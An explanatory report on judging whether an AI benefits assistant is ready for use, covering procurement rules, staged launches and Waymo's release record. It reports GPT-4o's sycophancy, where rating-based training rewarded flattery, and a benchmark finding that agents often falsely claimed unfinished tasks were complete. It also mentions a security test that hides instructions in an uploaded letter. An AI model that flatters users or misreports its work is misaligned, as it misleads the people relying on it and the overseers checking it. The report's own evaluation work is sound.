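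Training was part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up reflects how the user feels about a reply at the time. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brave, and any rating comes long before the consequences. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

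The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied on the same kind of signal as training. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval in training was likely to win it again in the trial. Adding more users wouldn't have helped. Suppose people prefer the flattering reply in 55% of comparisons. After 100 comparisons, that result could easily be chance. After 10,000, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the worse model would almost certainly win.

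Wide use exposed the fault within days, partly through users' feedback. Feedback from a large public can therefore be valuable, if someone looks at what people complain about as well as the average rating. The size of the audience was not evidence that the update was good, because it reached people who had never chosen it.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. The episode is old for AI and doesn't show how today's models behave. But the incentive remains. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observed in July 2026 that sycophancy raises satisfaction scores while making systems less reliable.

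### A billion users and 37% of companies

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. Very wide use can therefore coexist with modest measured benefit. But the two figures measure different things, and many people use ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to a company's profits.

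A high count of weekly users shows that people find a product worth returning to, which is some evidence that it is useful, but it shows almost nothing about serious harm. If a system with 1.2 billion weekly users seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them each week, that would be 12,000 people, and the user count would look about the same whether or not they came back.

Profit isn't a measure of safety either. A company may make more money if its AI wrongly rejects customers' claims. And the 63% of companies that didn't report an effect may have safe and useful systems whose benefits go to staff or customers, or are too small to show in the accounts.

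Wide adoption can also be too recent to show much about harms that take years to appear. In Richwine and colleagues' survey, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, so most of those hospitals can't have had it for long.

### When market evidence is strong

Long use can reveal rare harms that no affordable test would find, but only if people report them. Suppose the vendor's assistant has handled a million conversations and nobody has reported a serious error. If every error would lead to a report, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. If only one error in 100 would, the calculation becomes:

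upper limit = 3 / (0.01 × 1,000,000) = 3 in 10,000

That allows up to 300 serious errors in the same million conversations. Claimants who don't know that an answer was wrong can't report it, so a county should ask how the vendor looks for errors before it is reassured by a lack of reports.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where incident reporting is mandatory, and with medicines, which regulators keep monitoring after approval. The United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures, so a good record in use is much weaker evidence for an AI system than for an aircraft.

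Renewals are more informative than first purchases because the buyer has seen the product at work. But some customers renew out of habit, as the hospitals that stayed with Epic's original tool show. The most useful reference for the county would be another benefits office that has measured the assistant's wrong answers for a year and chose to stay when it could easily have left. An office that left would be the next most useful. Talking to one office of either kind would help the county more than the figure of 400.

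Insurance is potentially the strongest market signal, since an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, but some insurers have tried to avoid covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude liability for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. That month, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to approve or reject insurers' outstanding requests quickly.

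The requests for exclusions suggest that wide adoption had not convinced these insurers that they understood the risk. An exclusion doesn't show that a particular system is dangerous, though. Insurers set prices from records of past claims, and for AI those records are short. They also have to worry about many claims at once, because a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day.

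Other firms saw an opportunity to sell insurance for AI risks. AIUC, for example, sells it alongside its AIUC-1 certificate, although another insurer may bear the losses. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require insurance that explicitly covers AI risks when they buy from leading developers. The proposal is sensible, though two of the paper's many contributors work for AIUC, which could benefit from it.

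Even an insurer with its own money at stake considers only losses it might have to pay for. If a claimant misses a deadline because of a wrong answer and never finds out why, the insurer pays nothing. The county can still ask to see the vendor's policy, and should check whether it excludes AI, how much it would pay, and whether it covers claimants' financial losses as well as the vendor's legal costs.

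## What must be shown before a system goes live?

The benefits vendor has offered test results, a certificate, a customer count and an old outside evaluation, but the county still doesn't know how the assistant would perform in its own office. Production readiness is a claim about one system, one use and one operator. Here the claim might be that this version of the assistant, with its current instructions, documents and supporting staff, can answer general questions about housing support on the county's website at a risk the county accepts. The county would need further evidence before it let the assistant decide benefits claims.

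### Beyond a score

A test score can help with the first row of this table, if the test used local cases. The other rows need separate evidence.

| What the county has to show | How it could find out |
|---|---|
| Correct answers on local cases | Run the assistant on real past questions and mark it against the county's rules |
| Safe failure | Ask questions it can't answer, cut off its documents, and see whether it passes claimants to a person |
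| Trained staff | Plant wrong answers among those that staff review, and count how many they catch |
| Security | Try to get another claimant's details out of it, or hide instructions in an uploaded letter |
| A way to withdraw it | Switch it off on a busy day and see whether the phone lines cope |
| Incident handling | Report an invented error and time how long staff take to find everyone it affected |
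| A named person who can stop it | Check that this person, or a deputy, can do so without asking the vendor or a manager |

Planting errors is a way to measure human oversight. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of answers wrong and staff catch 12 of 20 planted errors. About 0.8% of all answers would then be wrong and reach claimants uncorrected. Twenty is a small sample, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.3%.

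Withdrawing the assistant gets harder over time. On launch day, the people who used to answer the phones are still employed. If the county later cuts their jobs, it can still turn the assistant off, but nobody will be left to help claimants. The county should therefore repeat the drill before making the cuts.

Handling an incident may also mean warning people outside the county. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems that people can use to report flaws in AI and found that only three accept anonymous reports. Organisations that receive a report don't share it with others by default, so a fault that the county reports to its vendor could keep affecting other offices that use the same model.

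### Can a benchmark set a readiness mark?

Some benchmark makers offer a score as a test of readiness. *AssetOpsBench* (2026), a post by IBM researchers on Hugging Face, describes a benchmark for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. It has more than 140 scenarios, built on sensor readings, work orders and 53 known ways for machines to fail. The benchmark scores agents on whether they complete the task, retrieve the right data, check results, take steps in the right order, explain themselves and avoid making things up.

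The post sets 85 points as "the threshold for deployment readiness" but gives no reason for choosing that number. No model reached it. GPT-4.1 came closest, with 68.2 for planning and 72.4 for carrying out tasks. The four model families tested are old, and the project has yet to add newer ones to its leaderboards, so the post is not good evidence about current agents.

Even a well-chosen pass mark might not show that an agent is ready for deployment. If the six criteria counted equally, an agent with 90 on five of them and 60 on the criterion for not making things up would score 85. The mark is also the same for an agent that summarises work orders and one that can shut down a cooling system. An agent with 72 points might be usable for summaries that an engineer reads before acting, while one with 90 might be unfit to run unsupervised. A score on shared scenarios also cannot show whether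 staff at a particular plant would notice a bad work order.

The benchmark is more useful for finding faults. Across 881 records of agents at work, 31.2% of the failures were poor recovery from errors and 23.8% were claims to have completed an unfinished task. A plant manager could turn each of these into a local test of safe failure. Patel, Zhou and colleagues describe the online platform in *AssetOpsBench-Live* as a demo ready for competitions, but comparing agents is much easier than clearing one for use.

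Singapore AISI suggests two other ways to set a threshold. An evaluator can list failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and retest until they are gone. For everything else, the evaluator can compare the system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people doing the same job. The county could use both, for instance by tolerating no wrong appeal deadlines and otherwise requiring the assistant to be at least as accurate as its staff.

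### A launch in stages

Launching in stages lets the county collect evidence while few people, or none, are exposed to mistakes. The county should decide what would end each stage before that stage begins, because a team that has spent months on a project will find reasons to carry on.

In a **replay on past cases**, the county takes, say, 600 old enquiries, has an experienced officer check the right answers, and runs the assistant on them. This is the cheapest way to test local knowledge, and the county can add extra examples of rare situations where a mistake would be serious. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reach the system as users will, with the same filters and memory, but in an isolated copy so that tests can't alter live records. A single wrong appeal deadline should halt the stage until the vendor has fixed the cause. Replay can't show how claimants would respond to the assistant,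 because the old conversations are already over.

In **silent running**, the assistant receives live questions, but staff answer them as usual and claimants never see its replies. This stage adds the current month's mix of questions, real typing errors and the heavy load of busy days. If staff and the assistant disagree on 60 of 1,000 questions, a senior officer needs to judge only those 60 to find out which side is more accurate. Suppose the assistant is right on 40 and staff on 20. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 70 such comparisons. The officer should also check a sample of the questions on which staff and the assistant agree, since both may be wrong. The county should stop here if the assistant does worse than staff or often loses access to its documents.

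In a **limited pilot**, some claimants use the assistant for real, with staff close by. This is the first stage that measures what people do with the answers. The Oxford study of medical chatbots found that people using a model could do far worse than the model alone. If the county chooses the claimants at random, it can compare outcomes as well as answers. It would need about 1,060 claimants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed deadlines from 5% to 8%. The pilot would end if staff failed to catch a serious error or if there were clear signs that claimants were giving up.

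**Staged expansion.** More people bring rarer problems to light, and the evidence so far can set the pace. By the rule of three, n conversations without a serious error put the error rate below about 3/n. If the county can put right at most H serious errors in a stage, the next stage should be no longer than:

H × n / 3

After 3,000 conversations without a serious error, a county that could correct one such error would allow another 1,000. Each further stage without a serious error then increases the total by a third. A county that could correct three errors could double the total each time. The formula assumes that new users resemble the old ones, so a county that adds a language or benefit would have to return to a pilot for those new users.

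**Monitoring.** Checking continues after the expansion ends. Suppose staff mark 200 random answers a week, the county accepts an error rate of 1%, and it pauses the assistant whenever they find six or more errors. At the accepted rate, the county would pause the assistant needlessly about once in 60 weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, the chance of a pause in the first week would be 93%. A rise to 2% would trigger a pause only about one week in five, so the county should also add up results over several weeks. For the worst errors, such as revealing someone's records, one case should be enough to pause the assistant.

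### How Waymo decides to release its software

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published more about its decisions to go live than most AI developers, and its cars have driven far enough for outsiders to compare those decisions with the results. It moved from pilots with a human driver to driverless deployment through four approvals between July 2019 and August 2023, according to its letter to California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2024).

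Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the company's twelve release criteria. Seven concern how the car drives:

- avoiding collisions that other road users start
- predicted collision rates compared with human drivers
- not stopping or getting stranded where it blocks others
- obeying traffic rules
- behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
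- rare situations that could cause severe injury
- software bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause

The other five cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks that the system meets its requirements, tracking of known risks, and monitoring on the road, which can lead to a partial or complete suspension of the service.

Each approval covers one hardware and software configuration, on one type of vehicle, for one use and in stated places. Each criterion has an owner, who recommends targets in advance and reports on each release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports, and a Safety Board decides. The board can limit the weather conditions, total mileage, share of miles in each city and speed of the rollout.

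The board weighs the twelve results together instead of combining them into a score. No criterion outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. This avoids the problems of weighted totals but leaves much to judgement. Favarò and colleagues left out numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, so an outsider can't use the paper to check whether a given release met the criteria.

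Waymo also has a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. In the safety case, Waymo argues that its release criteria are reasonable and that it applies them. The people who write it work at Waymo but separately from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias.

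In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and found that the programme followed an industry guide and the international standard ISO 15026-2. They also spent several days observing the remote staff who advise cars in confusing situations. This evidence about process makes it more likely that Waymo follows its own method, but the auditors did not announce a finding that the cars' remaining risk is acceptable.

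### The crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table gives crash counts calculated from Waymo's published rates.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
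| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are slightly too narrow because they assume that crashes are random, independent events and that the human rate is exact. The human injury rate is adjusted upward because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately.

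Another analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Waymo does not control. The institute counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

This is much better evidence than most AI systems have, but the comparison covers only surface streets and pools many software versions. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer cautions that today's technology may differ from what drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total because its service has grown, and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics.

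### Where the fixes failed

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides nationwide, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

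California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because incursions kept happening after earlier corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, but it still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

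Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy and that nobody had been hurt. The other followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

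TÜV SÜD had looked at a similar skill two years earlier. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that closed-course tests had confirmed the cars' ability to recognise officers' instructions. Both findings can be true, because a car may recognise a hand signal reliably on a test track and still fail to respond correctly when a truck passes in front of the officer.

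Waymo finished installing new software on 17 November 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and it issued a recall that December. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, puts the number of vehicles at 3,067. On 6 November 2026, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator said that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica.

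The crash record still gives a passenger on a city street good reason to think the car safer than an average human driver. But under its readiness process, the company returned the cars to freeways before fixing the fault. Crash counts would not have revealed the fault, because no car had hit anyone in the construction zones. The regulator acted on near misses, which happen sooner and more often than injuries. The county could likewise count wrong deadlines that staff catch in time, without waiting for a claimant to lose money.

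### How long the evidence lasts

A certificate has a renewal date, but the results of a launch can go out of date the next morning. How much the county needs to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new underlying model | Every stage, starting with replay |
| New instructions for the assistant | Replay and a short silent run |
| A new tool, such as access to case files | Security and safe-failure checks, then a pilot |
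| New benefit rules | The answer key for past cases, then replay |
| New staff or duties | Planted errors and the switch-off drill |

The fourth row is easy to forget because the assistant itself hasn't changed. If the legislature moves a deadline, a correct answer can become wrong within days.

An update can do harm even if the score stays the same. If the old and new versions each get 12 of the 600 past cases wrong, they may have failed on different cases. Someone should read each newly wrong answer. A fix is a change too, as the school buses showed, and someone needs to test whether the fault is gone.

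Repeating everything for every small update would be impractical, so the FDA lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the methods and pass marks it will use to test them, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Significant changes outside the plan generally still need one.

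The county could agree on a small version of such a plan with its vendor. The plan might let the vendor correct office addresses at any time, but allow a new model only after it passes the past cases with no new serious errors and runs silently for a week. Access to case files would fall outside the plan and need a new decision. The plan's weakness is that every update relies on the same tests, so the county should add new cases as claimants' questions change.

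### The cost of waiting

Readiness checks can do harm by delaying a system that would have helped people. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. By Waymo's own record, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected in 271.3 million miles. If that comparison is right, each million miles of surface-street driving lost to delay would have meant about three more injury crashes.

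The argument is strong for systems that are already better than what they would replace. But someone has to show that they are better, and Waymo had no comparable record on freeways. An assistant that replaces a four-hour telephone queue may deserve a quicker launch than one that replaces an experienced adviser.

The amount of checking can also depend on the harm at stake. A check is worth doing if

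p × L > C

where p is the chance that it will catch a fault the other checks would miss, L is the loss that fault would cause, and C is the cost of the check, including the benefits lost to delay. Suppose a month of silent running would cost the county $30,000 and has a 10% chance of catching such a fault. If the fault would cost claimants $500,000, the expected saving is $50,000 and the month is worthwhile. For a tool that helps staff search old circulars, where the loss might be $20,000, the expected saving is only $2,000. Replay on a few dozen searches and an address for complaints would probably do.

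These estimates are easy to skew, and the office has an incentive to skew them because it gains from an early launch while claimants bear most of the losses. Someone other than the project's sponsor should therefore estimate L. The county could also launch the assistant's lower-risk uses first. The assistant could help people find forms and opening hours after a short pilot, while staff continue to handle questions about entitlement until the longer checks are done.

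## How should a buyer weigh the evidence?

Several governments have set out what evidence their agencies should collect when they buy AI. The rules differ most on whether the agency must run its own tests of the system. None of them binds an American county, but the benefits office can borrow from them.

### What public purchasing rules ask for

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) is the main American rule. This memorandum, usually cited as M-25-22, comes from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend and manage. It requires agencies to test the systems that vendors propose, as far as practicable, before choosing one, and it covers contracts that agencies put out for bids from the end of September 2025.

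The contract must let the agency test the system's performance and risks regularly after the purchase, for instance every quarter. The tests must use data that the agency has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system handles in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. The agency may let the vendor run the tests, but it must then watch closely and, where practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. The benefits vendor's bare statement about 520 clean prompts would not meet that standard.

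M-25-22 doesn't apply to common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. It would cover an assistant built for benefits offices, but perhaps not a similar assistant included as a minor feature of a popular office suite.

A second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025), relies on the vendor's own documents. It directs agencies that buy large language models to make sure the models are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must request at least the acceptable use policy, the model or system card, user guidance and a way to report bad outputs. The card will often include benchmark scores. Agencies can also ask for the vendor's bias tests and the methods behind them. M-26-04 does not require agencies to run tests, though M-25-22 still applies. An agency can end the contract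 if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. M-26-04 lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, has since given agencies a stronger right to test. Its clause for contracts involving language models took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on the clause, says these tests can cover the system as the vendor has configured it for the agency's users. A test of a separate demonstration copy could miss a fault in the real product. But the clause doesn't require agencies to test, so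 it doesn't help those that never do.

The GSA clause also covers products that M-25-22 may miss, because it explicitly includes document and productivity tools. According to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data, and it overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreements. GSA adopted the clause as a departure from its regulations and formal rulemaking is to follow, so the wording may change.

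Britain and the EU rely more on guidance. The UK government's AI playbook of February 2025 advises departments to test a product fully before deployment and to keep checking it once it is live. The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of public buyers updated in March 2025, are voluntary. The version for high-risk systems commits the supplier to many of the AI Act's requirements and gives the buyer a right to audit. A public body that uses these clauses can enforce them now, although the Act's duties for most high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

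| Rule or guidance | Evidence it mainly relies on | Must the buyer test for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-22 | The agency's own tests, or vendor tests that the agency watches | Yes, as far as practicable |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | The vendor's documents and scores | No |
| GSA clause | The vendor's notices, plus any tests the government runs | No, but it may |
| UK playbook | The department's tests and live checks | The guidance advises it |
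| EU model clauses, high-risk version | The supplier's documents and assessments | No, but it may audit |

Neither American memorandum lists an AI certificate or a customer count as evidence to collect. The county can still give certificates and customer counts some weight, but it would have to decide how much.

### Putting numbers on the benefits file

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The county would accept an assistant that gives a harmful answer once in 2,000 conversations, but not one that does so once in 1,000. Before opening the file, it considers the two equally likely. For each piece of evidence, it then multiplies the odds that the assistant is acceptable by a likelihood ratio, which is inverted relative to the earlier calculations.

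The 520 clean prompts multiply the odds that the assistant is acceptable by about 1.3. The county guesses that 90% of acceptable assistants and 75% of unacceptable ones come from vendors that hold the certificate, so the certificate multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.75, or 1.2. It also guesses that an acceptable assistant is 1.2 times as likely as an unacceptable one to attract 400 customers.

| Evidence | Factor | Chance that the assistant is acceptable |
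|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 50% |
| 520 clean prompts | 1.3 | 56% |
| Certificate | 1.2 | 61% |
| 400 customers | 1.2 | 65% |
| Then *either* two harmful answers in a 5,000-case local pilot | 3.05 | 85% |
| *or* five harmful answers in the same pilot | 0.38 | 42% |

A harmful answer is twice as likely from the unacceptable assistant as from the acceptable one, so each one halves the odds that the assistant is acceptable. Each harmless answer raises those odds by about 0.05%, and nearly 5,000 of them raise the odds about 12-fold. The pilot's factor is therefore about 3 with two harmful answers, which divide the 12 by four, and 0.38 with five, which divide it by 32.

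The vendor's entire file raised the county's estimate from 50% to 65%. The county's pilot could then raise it to 85% or lower it to 42%, mostly because the pilot has almost ten times as many cases as the vendor's test. The pilot also uses the county's own questions, so the county doesn't have to assume that the vendor's prompts resemble them.

The pilot's result can still be misleading. An acceptable assistant would give five or more harmful answers in 5,000 about one time in nine, and an unacceptable one would give two or fewer about one time in eight. The result also depends on staff noticing the harmful answers. If they catch only 60% of them, finding two multiplies the odds that the assistant is acceptable by only 1.1. That raises the chance that it is acceptable from 65% to 68%, compared with 85% if staff caught every harmful answer. The county could estimate how many the reviewers catch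 by planting errors, and a few hours spent doing this could affect the decision more than the certificate does.

If the pilot produces five harmful answers, the county should read them before rejecting the assistant. All five might come from one outdated circular that the vendor can replace in a day. The county would then test the corrected version on new cases.

### When two pieces of evidence are really one

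Multiplying the factors assumes that each item adds information that the others don't. That assumption is wrong if the certifier relied only on the vendor's test.

Out of 1,000 acceptable assistants and 1,000 unacceptable ones, about 771 of the acceptable and 594 of the unacceptable would get through 520 prompts without a harmful answer. If the certifier approves every vendor that shows it a clean report, and some of the others too, 900 of the acceptable assistants and 750 of the unacceptable ones might be certified. Every assistant with a clean report would then have a certificate, so seeing both documents would leave the county with the same 771 and 594 assistants, and the same factor of 1.3. Multiplying by 1.2 for the certificate would count the test twice.

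The right factor for a second piece of evidence is how much more often acceptable assistants have it than unacceptable ones, counting only assistants that already have the first. A certifier that ran different tests, or checked how the vendor corrects mistakes, could still add evidence. The county should ask what the certifier did beyond reading the vendor's results.

Customers can cause the same problem if they bought the assistant because it was certified. The next table shows how much these assumptions matter.

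| What the county counts from the vendor's file | Before the pilot | After two harmful answers | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, certificate and customers, all separate | 65% | 85% | 42% |
| Test and customers, because the certifier relied on the test | 61% | 83% | 37% |
| Test only, because the customers relied on the certificate too | 56% | 80% | 33% |
| Nothing | 50% | 75% | 28% |

Counting everything rather than nothing changes the final figure by only 10 to 14 percentage points, while the final figures for the two pilot results differ by more than 40 points in every row. A county with limited time should therefore spend it on the pilot rather than on debating whether the certificate's factor should be 1.2 or 1.1. That factor could be below 1 if careless vendors are more eager than careful ones to get certified. With a factor of 0.75, the county's final figure would be 78% after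 two harmful answers.

### Why the old evaluation stays out

The table also leaves out the outside evaluation in the vendor's file, because it covered the previous version and the vendor hasn't explained what changed.

Suppose the report was favourable, and that 60% of acceptable assistants and 20% of unacceptable ones would have earned one like it. The report would then multiply the odds that the tested version is acceptable by 3. If the update only corrected some office addresses, nearly all of that factor would still apply to the new version. If the vendor replaced the underlying model and the new version's quality is unrelated to the old one's, the factor is 1. If these two cases are equally likely, the factor is about 1.7. The county can't choose between these figures without knowing what the vendor changed, so the cautious course is to leave the report out until the vendor tells it.

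The report may still describe faults that the county can look for in the new version. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. If the evaluator had written "valid until the vendor changes the model," the county would not have had to guess whether the findings still applied.

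### How sure is sure enough?

Whether a figure of 85% justifies buying depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the county thinks that launching an unacceptable assistant would be five times as bad as turning down an acceptable one. It should go ahead only if the chance that the assistant is acceptable is above 5/6, or 83%. A pilot with two harmful answers would just meet that threshold, but one with three would leave the chance at 74%, which is too low. If the bad launch were 100 times as bad, the county would need 99%, and even a pilot of 5,000 cases with no harmful answers would raise the chance to only 96%.

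The starting estimate also affects the result. After seeing the same file and the same two harmful answers, an official who began at 20% would finish at 59%, and one who began at 80% would finish at 96%. Running more cases would be a better use of their time than arguing about whose starting point was right, since a large enough pilot would bring their estimates close together.

Most of these numbers are guesses, and the result looks more precise than it is, so the county shouldn't publish "85%" as if it had measured it. The calculation is still useful because it makes people write their guesses down. An official who thinks the certificate should settle the matter would have to defend a factor much larger than 1.2 and explain why so few careless vendors could get certified.

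The calculation also covers only harmful answers. An assistant could pass it and still be too slow, too expensive or so cautious that it sends every claimant to the telephone queue. The county needs a separate minimum standard for each of these problems.

### What to ask for, and what to put in the contract

Each kind of evidence is useful, but each can become outdated or cover less than it first appeared to. The last column lists the contract term that helps most when that happens.

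| Kind of evidence | Use it to | Ask the vendor | Do not infer | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design-time evaluation score | Rule out common faults and compare versions | Which version did you test, on what prompts, and who marked the answers? | That rare harms are absent, or that answers about local rules are right | **Version notice**, with time to test the replacement |
| Independent validation | Check the vendor's claims without taking its word | Did the evaluator help to design what it tested, and what did it leave out? | That the findings apply to a later version | **Audit rights**, for the county or an evaluator it chooses |
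| Certification | See how the vendor manages changes, records and complaints | What is in scope, and what did the certifier test itself? | That the assistant's answers are correct | **Certificate notice**, if a certifier suspends it or narrows its scope |
| Market uptake | Find similar offices to talk to | Which benefits offices use it, and which have left? | That the other customers tested it | **Incident reports**, including faults that other customers found |
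| Production readiness | Decide whether to go live, and for which questions | Can we test the live set-up with our own cases and staff? | That the result will survive a change of model, rules or staff | **Exit**, with rights to suspend use and take the county's data |

Desai recommends asking who designed the controls, because an assessor reviewing its own earlier advice may not be objective. She also recommends asking whether the assessors had the right expertise, which matters here because few people know both AI testing and benefits law.

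**Version notice** must come early enough for the buyer to act on it. Zava reports that under the GSA clause, a contractor replacing a model must make reasonable efforts to give the buyer access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days if the new version is major, and at least 15 if it is minor. If the benefits office gets 100 questions each working day, it could silently run the new version on about 2,100 questions in 30 days, or about 1,100 in 15. Even if none of the answers were harmful, the odds that the new version is acceptable would rise by a factor of only about 2.9 after 30 days, or 1.7 after 15. The county should ask for a longer period or have a large set of past cases ready to run on the first day.

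The clause also gives contractors seven days to report a change that makes the model noticeably less accurate or weakens its safeguards. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that doesn't check for such changes never has to report them. A county that copies this term should also require the contractor to rerun agreed tests after every update.

The vendor doesn't always control when a model is retired. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. If the benefits vendor had built its assistant on that model and waited a month to tell the county, the county would have had about a month left to test a replacement. The GSA clause gives the contractor five business days to pass on such a notice. Test tools can be withdrawn too. Zava points out that OpenAI had scheduled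 its Evals dashboard to shut down on 30 November as well, so the county has good reason to keep its test cases and marking rules in its own files.

**Audit rights** should cover the live system and give access to whoever runs the tests. The vendor may reasonably want to limit how many questions the county sends or keep its own instructions to the model confidential, but it has a much weaker case for choosing the questions. Under M-25-22, federal contracts also can't stop an agency from sharing test methods and results internally. The county should go further and get permission to show its results to other public bodies.

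**Incident reports** need a deadline and a definition of an incident. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives a 72-hour limit for telling the government about a material violation of the clause. But if the assistant gives someone the wrong appeal deadline, that might not violate the contract, so the county should list the errors it most wants reported, including those at other offices that use the assistant.

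Exit terms determine whether the county can act on unfavorable evidence. If leaving would cost more than the assistant saves, the county may keep using it even after a poor test result. M-25-22 requires federal contracts to address the risk of getting stuck with one vendor, for example through rights to move data and models elsewhere. It also encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one falls short. The GSA clause also requires the vendor to prove that it has deleted the government's data at the end of the contract, including copies inside fine-tuned models and search indexes.

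Exit terms also have limits. Will reports that when the government ends a contract for cause, GSA capped the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the order's value. Under a similar clause, the county could recover at most $50,000 on a $200,000 order. If shutting the system down cost $120,000, the county would pay at least $70,000, even though the vendor was at fault. The county should estimate the shutdown cost before signing.

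A single county can't expect to have GSA's bargaining power. If the vendor will agree to only some of these terms, the rights to test the live system and to leave the contract are probably the most valuable, because they let the county find a fault that nobody told it about and stop using the assistant.

### Buyers too small to test

Many offices will say they can't run a 5,000-case pilot. If an officer takes three minutes to check each answer, 5,000 cases take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work, which isn't realistic for an office with four staff.

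Ten offices could share the work of checking 5,000 cases. Each would check 500, which takes about 25 hours. They would need to use the same version of the AI system with the same settings and agree on what counts as harmful. The pooled result would be good evidence about how the system handles rules that all ten apply, such as a state-wide appeal deadline, but would provide little evidence about how it handles one county's own housing scheme.

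Each office would still need some local cases, but far fewer, because it would use them to find common mistakes about local rules and rely on shared tests to find rare harms. If 300 questions about local rules draw no serious error, the rate of such errors is probably below 1%. That result barely helps distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, because it is less than 1.2 times as likely at the lower rate. But the 300 questions would very likely expose an assistant that had the income limit wrong, and they take about 15 hours.

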